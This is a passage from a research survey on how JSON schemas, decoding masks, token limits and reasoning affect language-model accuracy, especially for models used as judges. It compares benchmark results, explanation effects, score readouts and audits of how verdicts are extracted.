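The masking theorem helps explain Llama's loss. If the prompt stays the same, a mask can lower the score only when the scorer was accepting correct answers that the mask forbids. So at least a quarter of Llama's unmasked replies must have been correct answers in a form outside the enforced grammar. For example, Llama may have worked through each problem before opening the JSON object. The chapter does not print the schema, so it is unclear whether the enforced form had room for reasoning. If it had none, the 25 points measure the loss of reasoning. In another of Verma's experiments,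 which fits this account, Llama-3.1-8B already wrote tool calls in valid form, and enforcing a schema did not change its accuracy on them.

Lee and colleagues' full results suggest that the two studies conflict less than their headline results do. The 36-of-39 figure comes from prompts that contained both the schema and worked examples. When the prompts contained the examples but not the schema, the mask often lowered performance more. The table shows the loss for two of their models on MATH-500 in JSON.

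| Model | What the prompt showed | Loss without mask | Loss with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Examples | 4.0 points | 24.2 points |
| SmolLM3-3B | Schema and examples | 16.6 points | 21.9 points |
| Olmo3-7B | Examples | 2.0 points | 10.0 points |
| Olmo3-7B | Schema and examples | 11.0 points | 10.0 points |

For each model, the total loss with a mask is about the same whichever prompt is used. If the prompt shows the schema, the loss appears as soon as the prompt requests the format. If the prompt omits the schema, most of the loss appears only when the mask enforces the format. An experimenter could therefore attribute the loss to either the request or the mask, depending on whether the prompt showed the schema. Not every model follows this pattern, and the team sampled only one reply per question, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 20 points on 500 problems is too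 large to be chance.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing a schema greatly reduced accuracy in very small models. Three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters had an accuracy of 19.7% when the prompt only requested JSON, and 11.0% when they were forced to use a schema that held only the answer. Nearly all the enforced replies were valid. One of the three, SmolLM2, did better under enforcement because its unenforced JSON was so poor.

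In a second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn requests into calendar entries. Enforcing the schema cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. Every reply was valid in both conditions, so the mask had no invalid replies to block and something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt or the spacing and field order that the grammar required. Nguyen and colleagues, who matched prompts and formats carefully, found that masks helped.

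### Token limits, schemas and difficulty

A prompt that requests JSON is often longer and more demanding than one that doesn't. To control for this, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, tested four models on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset with three prompts. The first, 82 characters long, asked only for step-by-step reasoning. The second, 1,774 characters long, required JSON with fields for a restatement of the problem, every known value with its unit and role, likely pitfalls, a check on each step and much else. The third, the control, asked for the same content in prose under plain headings. Fan used no masks in this comparison.

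Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with all three prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with the short prompt, 80.7% with the prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3%. The longer instructions seemed to lower Haiku's score by 8 points and the JSON by a further 28. Fan argues that brackets, quotation marks and field order compete with the mathematics for a model's limited capacity, and that Sonnet had enough capacity for both.

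For Haiku, however, most of the loss in accuracy came from the 2,048-token limit. Its JSON replies reached the limit 49% of the time, and 45 of those 49 replies were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% of replies reached it, and accuracy rose to 84.0%, which is higher than Haiku's original score with the prose prompt. Haiku's results therefore give little support to the idea that JSON syntax itself lowers accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for it, because its replies never reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%.

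Verma's first measurement of Qwen3-8B's free-form answers on GSM8K had the same problem. Accuracy was 27.2% because thinking mode was on and the token limit cut the reasoning short. In another test on GSM8K, raising the limit from 256 to 512 tokens increased the same model's accuracy from 51.6% to 92.0%.

The token limit and the schema together account for most of the disagreement about Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues gave the model a limit of 8,192 tokens and a JSON schema with little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. Compared with free text, its MATH-500 score was 1.1 points higher when they only requested this schema and 3.0 points higher when they enforced it. Fan found a similar gain with an equally simple schema in a separate set of runs that varied how much the JSON had to contain.

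| What the prompt asked for | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning, then an answer | 86.0% | 92.3% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| JSON with only an answer | 89.7% | 91.7% | 17.0% | 53.7% |
| JSON with reasoning and an answer | 90.3% | 95.7% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| JSON with approach, steps and an answer | 86.0% | 93.7% | 54.3% | 47.1% |
| JSON with all the fields of the long schema | 55.3% | 93.0% | 42.3% | 36.3% |

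None of the four models lost more than a point when the JSON had a single reasoning field before the answer. When it had only an answer field, GPT-4o lost 39 points, a drop one would expect from losing its reasoning. The other three models did much better with that schema, and may have done so by writing out their working outside the JSON.

Sonnet scored 93.0% with the long schema, but only 60% and 63% when Fan repeated that condition later. Its scores in the other conditions held steady. Fan attributes the drop to changes in Anthropic's service and keeps the original figure. Even if that is right, a change that hurts only the longest schema is still a drawback of using that schema, so the evidence that Sonnet is unaffected by it is weak.

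Fan also argues that formats do harm mainly when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. On GSM8K's easier problems, no format made a significant difference to any of the four models. Across 16 combinations of model and harder benchmark, models that scored lower elsewhere tended to lose more from JSON. Fan also tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, on 133 AIME problems. Its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON, a net loss of seven problems that could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.092). Even a real loss at 96% would fit the theory badly, since Fan's rule of thumb is that formats are safe where a model scores above 90%.

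A forced tool call lowered scores the most in Fan's experiments. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text, 51% in JSON mode, 34% with the long schema and 10% when it had to submit its solution through a function. When forced to call the function, it wrote nothing beforehand, so any reasoning had to fit into the function's arguments. When Fan made the call optional, the model used the function on only 8 of 100 problems and scored 57%. The 10% score is probably the most practically important number in the study because forced calls are so common, although it comes from one rather old model.

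### Getting the accuracy back

If formats hurt performance by reducing reasoning, letting the model reason before it has to follow the format should undo the harm. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the two-pass method, the model answered in free text and a second call converted the answer to the required format. This was significantly better than a single formatted reply in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points.

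Their other method was to turn on thinking mode, which raised scores by 9.2 points on average. It improved 43 of the 72 comparisons but made 11 worse, most of them on logic puzzles. With thinking on, a required format lowered Qwen3-32B's score by about a point at most on any of the three tasks, compared with 6 or 7 points on each with thinking off. The format request was the same in both cases, so the request itself does little harm, and the harm arises when a model has to reason in the required format.

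The two-pass method did more than restore the accuracy lost to the format. On GPQA, Qwen3-8B's converted answers scored 6.8 points higher than the free answers they came from. The second call may have settled on a final answer where the free reply had left it unclear, in which case some of the gain comes from clearer answers rather than better reasoning. The method also roughly doubles the number of tokens. Neither two passes nor thinking mode helped everywhere. On writing tasks, where the required format was LaTeX, two passes recovered part of the lost quality and thinking mode recovered almost none.

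Fan tried a cheaper version, which asks for free reasoning and then JSON in one reply. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0% for Haiku 4.5, from 37.4% to 56.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 42.0% to 58.3% for GPT-4o, which is higher than GPT-4o's 53.0% in free text. Decoders such as CRANE build the same order, free reasoning before structured output, into the software.

But the JSON that followed the reasoning was far simpler than the long schema it was compared with, and that simplicity alone could account for much of the gain. Haiku had scored 86.0% with a schema of moderate length and no delay. GPT-4o-mini had scored only 47.1% with that schema, so the delay itself probably helped the weaker model.

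### Choosing from a short list

The experiment closest to a one-word verdict tests how models choose tools. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026; a different Lee from the one behind *The Format Tax*) had small Qwen3 models read a user's query and name one of ten tools, or answer "None" if no tool fitted. "None" was correct for half of the 400 items. A monitor faces a similar choice when it must name a violation or report none.

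A mask that restricts the model to the eleven labels also leaves it no room to write anything else. To separate these effects, Lee ran the same prompt under three conditions. In the first, the model could answer freely in up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped it at the end of the first line. The third combined the one-line limit with the mask. The table shows how accuracy changed on items whose correct answer was "None".

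| Model and language of the query | Stopping after one line | Adding the mask | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | −6.0 points | −23.5 points | −29.5 points |
| 0.6B, Korean | −20.0 points | +19.5 points | −0.5 points |
| 1.7B, English | −2.5 points | −24.0 points | −26.5 points |
| 1.7B, Korean | −11.5 points | −13.0 points | −24.5 points |
| 4B, English | 0.0 points | −8.8 points | −8.8 points |
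| 4B, Korean | −0.5 points | +2.0 points | +1.5 points |

For the smallest model in Korean, the short line cut accuracy from 64.0% to 44.0%, and the mask raised it to 63.5%. An experiment with only the free and masked conditions would therefore have found no effect. The mask helped mostly by making answers readable. It turned 698 wrong answers into a correct "None", and in 545 of those cases the unmasked reply had contained no readable answer. None of these cases was a correct decision that had lost the point to a scoring rule.

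The English losses have a different cause. The mask always allowed "None", and the software always picked the most likely token, so a model about to write a plain "None" would still have written it. Most of the lost answers must therefore have begun some other way, which the scorer accepted but the mask blocked. When the mask forced these models to output a label immediately, they often named a tool instead.

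The models also named tools more often when a tool was needed. On those items, the short line and the mask together raised accuracy in all six cases, by 10 to 63 points. Averaged over both kinds of item and all six cases, accuracy rose by 7.7 points, even though the models became significantly worse at declining to act in four of the six cases. If a mask shifted a monitor's threshold in the same way, it would change the balance between missed harm and false alarms, and overall accuracy might not reveal the change. This evidence comes from only three models of one family, with at most 4 billion parameters.

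A format request can also shift a one-word answer that requires no reasoning. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated a set of open choices, such as "Name a tree", and changed only the format of the reply. Six of the 44 models changed their answers detectably, all towards the most common answer. These questions have no right answer, so the result doesn't measure accuracy. But it suggests that a judge with no strong preference between labels might choose its usual one more often in JSON than in prose.

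### From mathematics to judging

Format constraints seem to hurt labelling, which includes giving a judge's verdict, less than problem solving. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested constrained decoding on 11 models. Models not trained to follow instructions often improved. Models with that training often did worse on tasks that required them to generate text but stayed stable on classification, which matches what Tam and colleagues had found with older models.

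Output format may affect performance less often than raw scores suggest, even on reasoning tasks. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, used causal inference to separate the effect of the format from that of the instructions around it. GPT-4o's scores on eight reasoning tasks rose in some cases and fell in others, but the researchers found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was even more resilient.

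As theory predicts, though, a short list of possible answers doesn't prevent losses when choosing among them takes many steps. Lee and colleagues found significant losses in 26 of their 48 tests on ZebraLogic, which is multiple choice. When Fan gave Haiku 4.5 multiple-choice questions from several subjects, JSON raised its accuracy on law by 15 points and lowered it on physics by 13. The JSON prompt asked for an analysis of each option, which suits a legal question better than a calculation. For a judge, checking whether an answer follows a written policy is probably more like the law questions, and verifying an unexplained number more like the physics questions.

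The losses won't be the same size in judging, partly because a judge can guess. Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers whenever it can solve the problem itself, and otherwise guesses. Under the tight token limit, the long schema cut the share of problems Haiku could solve from 88.7% to 52.5%. The same cut would lower the judge's accuracy from about 94% to 76%, a drop half as large. No model in these experiments compared two finished answers, so the results don't show whether a required format makes position bias worse.

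The warning about long schemas probably does apply to judges. A developer who wants an auditable judge may ask it to fill in a dozen fields, with a score and a justification for each criterion, much like Fan's long schema. The judge could run out of tokens before it reaches the verdict. Even with enough tokens, a weak model might reason worse, as GPT-4o-mini did.

Nearly all the large losses came from small or older models with thinking mode off. Thinking removed most of the loss on most tasks, and several current models always have it available. The judges most at risk are cheap ones that label each item in a single short reply. Developers often choose such judges for monitoring, where the number of items makes long reasoning expensive.

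## Benchmark comparisons of judges with and without reasoning

In most benchmarks for judges, each item has a question, two answers and a label for the better answer, so a judge that guesses is right about half the time. Researchers can measure the effect of reasoning by running the same judge on the same items with and without it and comparing how often it matches the labels. Reasoning raised the accuracy of some judges by ten points or more and lowered the accuracy of others.

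Several of these studies use RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs in four categories. Chat contains ordinary conversation, Chat Hard contains pairs with subtler differences, and Safety covers dangerous requests as well as harmless ones that look dangerous. Reasoning covers mathematics and code and makes up almost half of the pairs.

### Thinking mode on and off

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off. They used the same prompt in both modes and showed each judge every pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first answer could not raise its score.

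| Judge (thinking off → on) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 64.0% → 83.0% | 44.5% → 46.6% | 47.8% → 48.1% | 51.5% → 70.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 86.5% → 93.0% | 46.6% → 60.1% | 71.6% → 71.7% | 65.8% → 86.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.1% → 96.1% | 60.1% → 78.8% | 84.2% → 87.7% | 77.1% → 96.1% |

Thinking raised each model's average score across the four categories by about 10 points. All three gained more than 18 points on mathematics and code, but none gained more than 4 on Safety. The smallest judge scored below 50% on Chat Hard and Safety with or without thinking, so thinking did not make up for a lack of basic ability.

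Thinking also required fairly little extra computation. For the 4B model, it multiplied the number of arithmetic operations by 1.8 on average. Adding seven worked examples to the plain prompt instead multiplied the number by 8.2 and raised accuracy by only 4.5 points. The ratio for thinking looks small partly because the count includes reading the question and both answers, which the judge has to do in either mode.

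Safety was the exception. When the team turned thinking off and added a written rubric, the 4B model reached 95.3%, compared with 87.7% for thinking without a rubric. The 1.7B model reached 84.5%, compared with 71.7%. The rubrics described what a proper refusal contains and penalised refusals of harmless requests. A clear policy seems to have helped these judges more than thinking did. The main comparison doesn't combine thinking with a rubric, and the two might work better together.

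The team also checked whether irrelevant changes altered the 4B judge's verdicts on a sample of 1,000 pairs. Swapping the answers left 83.4% of verdicts unchanged without thinking and 91.3% with it. Adding a sentence saying that 90% of people preferred one answer left 86.6% and 91.8% unchanged. Padding the worse answer with extra words changed the most verdicts, leaving 73.9% unchanged without thinking and 83.5% with it. On Chat Hard, however, labeling one assistant as ChatGPT, Qwen3 or a human expert swayed the judge slightly more often when it was thinking.

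### Consistency without labels

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured consistency alone. Their test, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge sees each pair in both orders and may declare a tie. SAGE's first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflict:

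$$\text{IPI} = \frac{\text{pairs with conflicting verdicts}}{15}$$

The other measure, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, whichever of each pair it sees first. None of these pairs adds to IPI, but no ranking fits all three preferences. Reversing the preference for C over A would make them fit, and that means changing the verdict in both orders, so the cycle adds 2 to TOV.

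Each pair with conflicting verdicts needs at least one change, so TOV is at least 15 times IPI. In practice it is only a little higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's IPI of 0.250 on SAGE's hard set accounts for 3.75 of its TOV of 4.08. The two measures therefore mostly capture the same fault, sensitivity to order and chance.

A judge that called every pair a tie would score a perfect zero on both measures. Feng and colleagues checked for such problems by comparing 13 models' scores with their error rates on two labelled benchmarks, and found rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.89. SAGE is therefore a reasonable guide to which model judges better, but it is weaker evidence about which of two prompts is better for one model, since a prompt could improve the scores just by producing more ties.

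In the main experiment, the judges wrote an explanation and then a verdict. In a follow-up, they were told to give only the verdict. The table shows IPI for six of the 13 judges. The six answers to each question came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

| Judge | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict alone | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict alone |
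|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.072 | 0.082 | 0.250 | 0.244 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.157 | 0.129 | 0.467 | 0.349 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.152 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.388 | 0.386 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.162 | 0.180 | 0.413 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.221 | 0.364 | 0.573 | 0.625 |

Without explanations, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues attribute the split on hard pairs to ability, arguing that only strong models can do without the explanation. That fits only some of the results. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-4B, did not become less consistent on hard pairs, while GPT-5-Chat did, slightly.

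Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a thinking model, so a prompt that forbids an explanation doesn't stop it from reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-0324 is more informative because it has no thinking mode, and its IPI on hard pairs still fell by a quarter. When two answers are about equally good, a judge that has to explain its choice must find some difference to write about, and it may find a different one each time. Another of the team's experiments gives this some support, since IPI fell by 16.1% when a judge first wrote one rubric for each question and applied it to all 15 pairs.

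### A score is a distribution

The best evidence against reasoning comes from Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. Their argument begins with the readout. A judge that scores an answer from 1 to 9 assigns a probability $p_k$ to each score $k$ before it writes one. Most software records only the likeliest score, which is the mode of this distribution. Software with access to the probabilities can instead compute the mean:

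$$\text{mean} = \sum_{k=1}^{9} k\,p_k$$

Suppose a judge scores two answers separately, with these probabilities:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Mode | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.8 |

Taking the mode gives both answers a 7 and discards the judge's preference for A. The mean is 0.4 higher for A because the judge leaned towards scores above 7 for A and below 7 for B.

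Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on RewardBench and on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with human preferences. Each judge scored answers one at a time, scored two answers together, and named the better of two, both with and without a short written explanation before the verdict. Counting RewardBench's four categories separately, this gave 120 comparisons between the two readouts, and the mean was more accurate in 92 of them.

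Ties explain most of the mean's advantage over the mode when judges score answers one at a time. Without explanations, the mode produced a tie on 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's RewardBench pairs, and a tie earns half a point. The mean picked the right answer on 69% of those pairs, 19 points more than the ties earned. That gain on 35% of the pairs should add nearly 7 points overall, and the actual difference was 7.1. On pairs where the mode picked a winner, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate.

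A finer scale doesn't reduce ties between modes. With 99 possible scores instead of 9, GPT-4o's modes tied in 20% of pairs, up from 17%. The model strongly favours multiples of five, so it rarely used the extra scores.

Removing the explanation often helped too. With the mean as the readout, judges using the two scoring formats did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The small models improved by a large margin when scoring answers one at a time on RewardBench. Llama rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, and Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained as a judge, rose from 64.6% to 75.2%. GPT-4o rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%. Averaged over the four judges, removing the explanation added 6.5 points with the mean and 1.4 with the mode.

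Reasoning narrowed the distribution of scores, which explains why the readout matters so much. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers on the nine-point scale, the standard deviation was about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. In the example above, the judge might write an explanation that concludes "a solid 7" for both answers and then give the score 7 a probability of 0.98 each time, so the two mean scores would be almost identical.

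Some of the lost spread is uncertainty about which explanation the judge would write. If $S$ is the score and $R$ is the reasoning, the variance of the score divides into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid R)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid R]\big)$$

Once the judge has written an explanation, its probabilities reflect only its uncertainty given that explanation, not how much the score would have changed with a different one, which the last term measures. Sampling many explanations and averaging their scores would account for this variation but take many times the compute. Wang and colleagues did not test that, and they used only one explanation prompt for each format, so a better prompt might have done less harm.

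### Scoring against ranking

Dropping the explanation no longer helped small models when they had to name the better of two answers, a task Wang and colleagues call ranking. The table gives accuracy under the mean readout, with and without the explanation.

| Judge | RewardBench, scoring singly | RewardBench, ranking | MT-Bench, scoring singly | MT-Bench, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.4% → 88.0% | 88.6% → 90.5% | 83.6% → 83.2% | 87.3% → 85.9% |
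| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.7% → 79.3% | 74.2% → 68.6% | 78.7% → 81.5% | 80.0% → 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.8% → 72.1% | 63.9% → 59.1% | 62.6% → 74.0% | 73.5% → 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.6% → 75.2% | 69.7% → 48.8% | 72.1% → 81.6% | 75.4% → 33.4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that ranking is harder for a model because it has to compare two answers at once. A small model then gains more by reasoning than it loses from the distribution. When the judge instead scored both answers in one reply, most of the need for an explanation disappeared, perhaps because writing the first score is already an intermediate step.

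Prometheus's score of 33.4% is well below the 50% or so expected from a judge that had merely lost its ability to compare answers. Prometheus chose the worse answer about two times in three, so it may have confused the labels, or the forced one-token reply may have been too unlike its training. The result shows that removing an explanation can make a small judge fail, but it is a poor estimate of how much deliberation helps in general.

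Ranking also depends on how the software combines the results from the two orders. Suppose a judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.30 when A comes second. Taking a verdict from each order produces a tie, with one vote for A and one for B. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.625, so A wins. When the judge could choose A, B or a tie, averaging before taking a verdict raised Llama's accuracy on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%. In the ranking part of the 120 comparisons, the team averaged first for the mean but took separate verdicts for the mode, so some of the mean's 92 wins come from this difference.

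Reasoning makes averaging less useful because it pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1. When GPT-4o ranked pairs, the average gap between its probabilities in the two orders was about the same with an explanation (0.086) as without one (0.087). But the average squared gap, which gives more weight to large gaps, was more than twice as large with an explanation (0.083 against 0.037). With an explanation, changing the order usually made little difference to the probability, but occasionally moved it almost all the way from one extreme to the other.

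Wang and colleagues' result doesn't strictly contradict Jayarao and colleagues' finding that thinking reduced position bias. The Jayarao study counted changed verdicts, while the Wang study measured how far the probabilities moved, and the two used different models and kinds of reasoning.

An experiment with longer lists suggests that the form of the reasoning also matters. GPT-4o ranked six answers to each MT-Bench prompt with 86.8% accuracy when it wrote the ranking directly. Accuracy fell to 83.7% when it first had to write an array with the winner of every possible pair. The array left no room for reasons, so the drop may not carry over to reasoning in free prose.

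### Newer judges and harder pairs

GPT-4o, the strongest judge in Wang and colleagues' study, is now an old model. It was also weak on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. *VERDICT* (Kalra and Tang, 2025) lists it at 56.6%, not far above guessing, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview at 75.4%. These are different models, so the gap doesn't measure the value of reasoning, but it raises the question of whether results from chat preferences hold when a judge has to find an error.

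In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison of Qwen3 judges with and without reasoning. They tested models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and the harder RewardBench 2. On all three benchmarks, reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and code. Gains on safety and knowledge were small, and accuracy sometimes fell. Larger models had less to gain because they were already more accurate without reasoning.

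The team read individual cases to find out why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to check intermediate steps. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious, and harmful when the judge broadened the question to include irrelevant considerations.

To see whether these cases are predictable, the team trained a small router, a network that uses the question and both answers to choose whether the judge should reason. On pairs like those in the router's training data, the routed judge matched and often beat the judge that always reasoned, with about half the computation. It could do better only if reasoning turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones and the router can partly predict which. Skipping reasoning can save many tokens, since Qwen3-4B used 3.4 times as many with reasoning on one set of training pairs and 11.2 times as many on another.

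Stronger models appear in Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, which has 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks.

| Judge | Thinking off | Thinking on | Thinking on, with a reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 75.7% | 82.3% |
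| Qwen3-4B | 73.1% | 74.9% | not tested |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually helps, but the effect is tiny, about nine pairs for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the answers in this benchmark contain an analysis before the conclusion, so the judge can check reasoning that is already written out. Turning thinking off also doesn't stop a judge from reasoning in its visible reply. If the prompt left room for that, removing all reasoning would have a larger effect.

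Reference answers helped far more than thinking did, as we would expect from the information-theoretic argument for tasks that depend on knowledge. A reference answer can supply a statute that the judge doesn't know and couldn't work out by thinking longer. Jayarao and colleagues found the opposite on RewardBench, which has much more mathematics. Thinking added 10.5 points to Qwen3-4B's accuracy there, and a reference answer added about 6.

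Thinking can also lower accuracy on labeling tasks. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), every judge tested was worse at spotting malicious prompts with thinking enabled, although the experiment allowed only a little of it.

The amount of reasoning a model does with thinking turned on varies widely between models. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five frontier models 100 moral scenarios with thinking on and off. With it on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per reply, while Qwen3.5 used 2,639. A null result for a model that barely thinks is therefore weak evidence about one that thinks at length. Experimenters can't run the comparison on current models whose thinking can't be turned off.

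### Why the comparisons disagree

Task difficulty explains part of the pattern. Reasoning helps most on mathematics and code, where a judge has to check several dependent steps, and least where the judgment depends on a policy, a fact or a quick impression. But the effect can also reverse on the same items, which difficulty can't explain. On RewardBench's Reasoning category, thinking raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 19 points. A short explanation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy there by 12 points when the model scored answers one at a time, but raised it by 14 points when the model ranked them.

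The Llama results all use the same model, pairs and readout, so the difference between them must come from whether Llama scored or ranked the answers and from the prompts used for each. When Llama scores, it produces a distribution for each answer, and small differences in probability can distinguish a correct solution from a flawed one. When it ranks, it has to make the whole comparison in a single token unless it can write out its reasoning first.

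The kind of reasoning probably matters too. Llama wrote a "short explanation" because the prompt asked for one. Qwen3's developers trained it to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this skill carries over to judging. A short explanation may commit a judge to a mistaken first impression that longer reasoning would give it a chance to notice and correct. No study here compared no reasoning, a short explanation and trained thinking in a single model using both readouts, so this remains a guess.

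How much a developer would notice depends on how their software reads the judge's score. In Wang and colleagues' single-answer scoring, software that reads only the printed score would have gained an average of 1.4 points from removing explanations, instead of the full 6.5. For such software, the case against reasoning is weak even with these older judges.

### What the labels leave out

Benchmark builders tend to discard the pairs that people disagree about. Wang and colleagues computed MT-Bench accuracy on the 1,132 of 1,814 comparisons that had unanimous human verdicts. Huang and colleagues kept a pair only if a human annotator confirmed the automatic label, but when they rechecked a sample, people agreed only about 80% of the time. With labels like these, a difference of less than a point between judging with and without reasoning is hard to interpret.

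The discarded pairs may also be the ones on which reasoning matters most. In Madur's experiment, thinking barely changed overall agreement between the models. But on the 21 scenarios where the models had been most divided, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. The experiment had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so it can't show whether the extra agreement made them better.

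The more accurate judge can also be the worse choice for a developer who needs calibrated probabilities. When GPT-4o ranked MT-Bench pairs, removing the explanation lowered its accuracy from 87.3% to 85.9%. But it also reduced the mean squared error of its probabilities from 0.136 to 0.101, measured against the average human verdict on all 1,814 comparisons. A developer choosing a judge for a leaderboard would therefore keep the explanation, but one setting a threshold for human review might do better without it.

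A matching label doesn't show why the judge chose the answer, but accuracy is still a useful guide to large differences between judges. Huang and colleagues had ten judges each pick the best of four answers to other legal questions. The judges' accuracy on the benchmark closely tracked how much their picks improved the results (a rank correlation of 0.98). But a judge's blind spots have much less chance to matter when it picks from four answers than when a policy is trained on its verdicts.

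## Audits of how verdicts are extracted

A judge's measured accuracy depends on whether the software recorded the verdict the judge gave. Audits have found that requiring verdicts in a set form largely stops software from losing or misreading them, but can also make the software record a choice before the judge has made one.

### Lost verdicts

In a pilot experiment for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers to 80 difficult user requests, ten times each. The prompt asked for "A", "B" or "tie" in free text, and the software found no verdict in about 24% of the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost no such failures on the same task.

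Gemini's failed replies reached the 4,096-token limit before giving the verdict at the end, although an explanation for this kind of comparison normally takes a few hundred tokens. The study attributes the extra length to loops, in which a model keeps repeating the same text, and suggests that a thinking budget of 128 tokens may have caused them.

Enforcing a schema with an explanation followed by a verdict cut the failures to about 0%. In the main experiment, each of the four judges gave valid verdicts at least 99.8% of the time on every benchmark it completed. The schema did not remove the judges' reasoning, since they still explained before choosing. It isn't clear why the schema worked so well, because a loop inside the explanation field would also have hit the token limit. A normal thinking budget might have prevented the loops too, so 24% is a poor estimate of how often free-text verdicts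 go missing in general.

Failures that depend on the length of a judge's reply can bias a result because judges probably write more about hard items. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers. On 800 easy pairs it writes short replies and is right 90% of the time. On 200 hard pairs it writes long replies and is right 60% of the time. A token limit cuts off half of the long replies, and the lost verdicts would also have been right 60% of the time.

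| What happens to the 100 verdicts | Correct | Counted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software reads all of them | 840 | 1,000 | 84.0% |
| The software drops them | 780 | 900 | 86.7% |
| The software marks them wrong | 780 | 1,000 | 78.0% |

Suppose a schema recovers every verdict, so the judge scores 84.0%. An experimenter who had been dropping the lost verdicts would conclude that the schema lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, and one who had been marking them wrong would conclude that it raised accuracy by 6. The judge made the same decisions with and without the schema. If the software had lost 100 verdicts at random, dropping them would have left the expected accuracy at 84%.

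Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*. In an extreme case, on a task about classifying software flaws, the benchmark's own scorer could parse only 2 of Gemma 4's 1,000 answers. It ignored the rest and reported 100.0% because both were right. Counting the unparsed answers as wrong would have given 0.2%. Neither figure describes the model well, since it scored 70.9% after the team fixed the prompt, settings and scoring.

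On another benchmark, GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because the benchmark limited output to five tokens and the model's host required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the scorer counted a few letters in the error messages as correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. The benchmark tested exam questions, but software that reads a judge's verdict can make the same mistakes.

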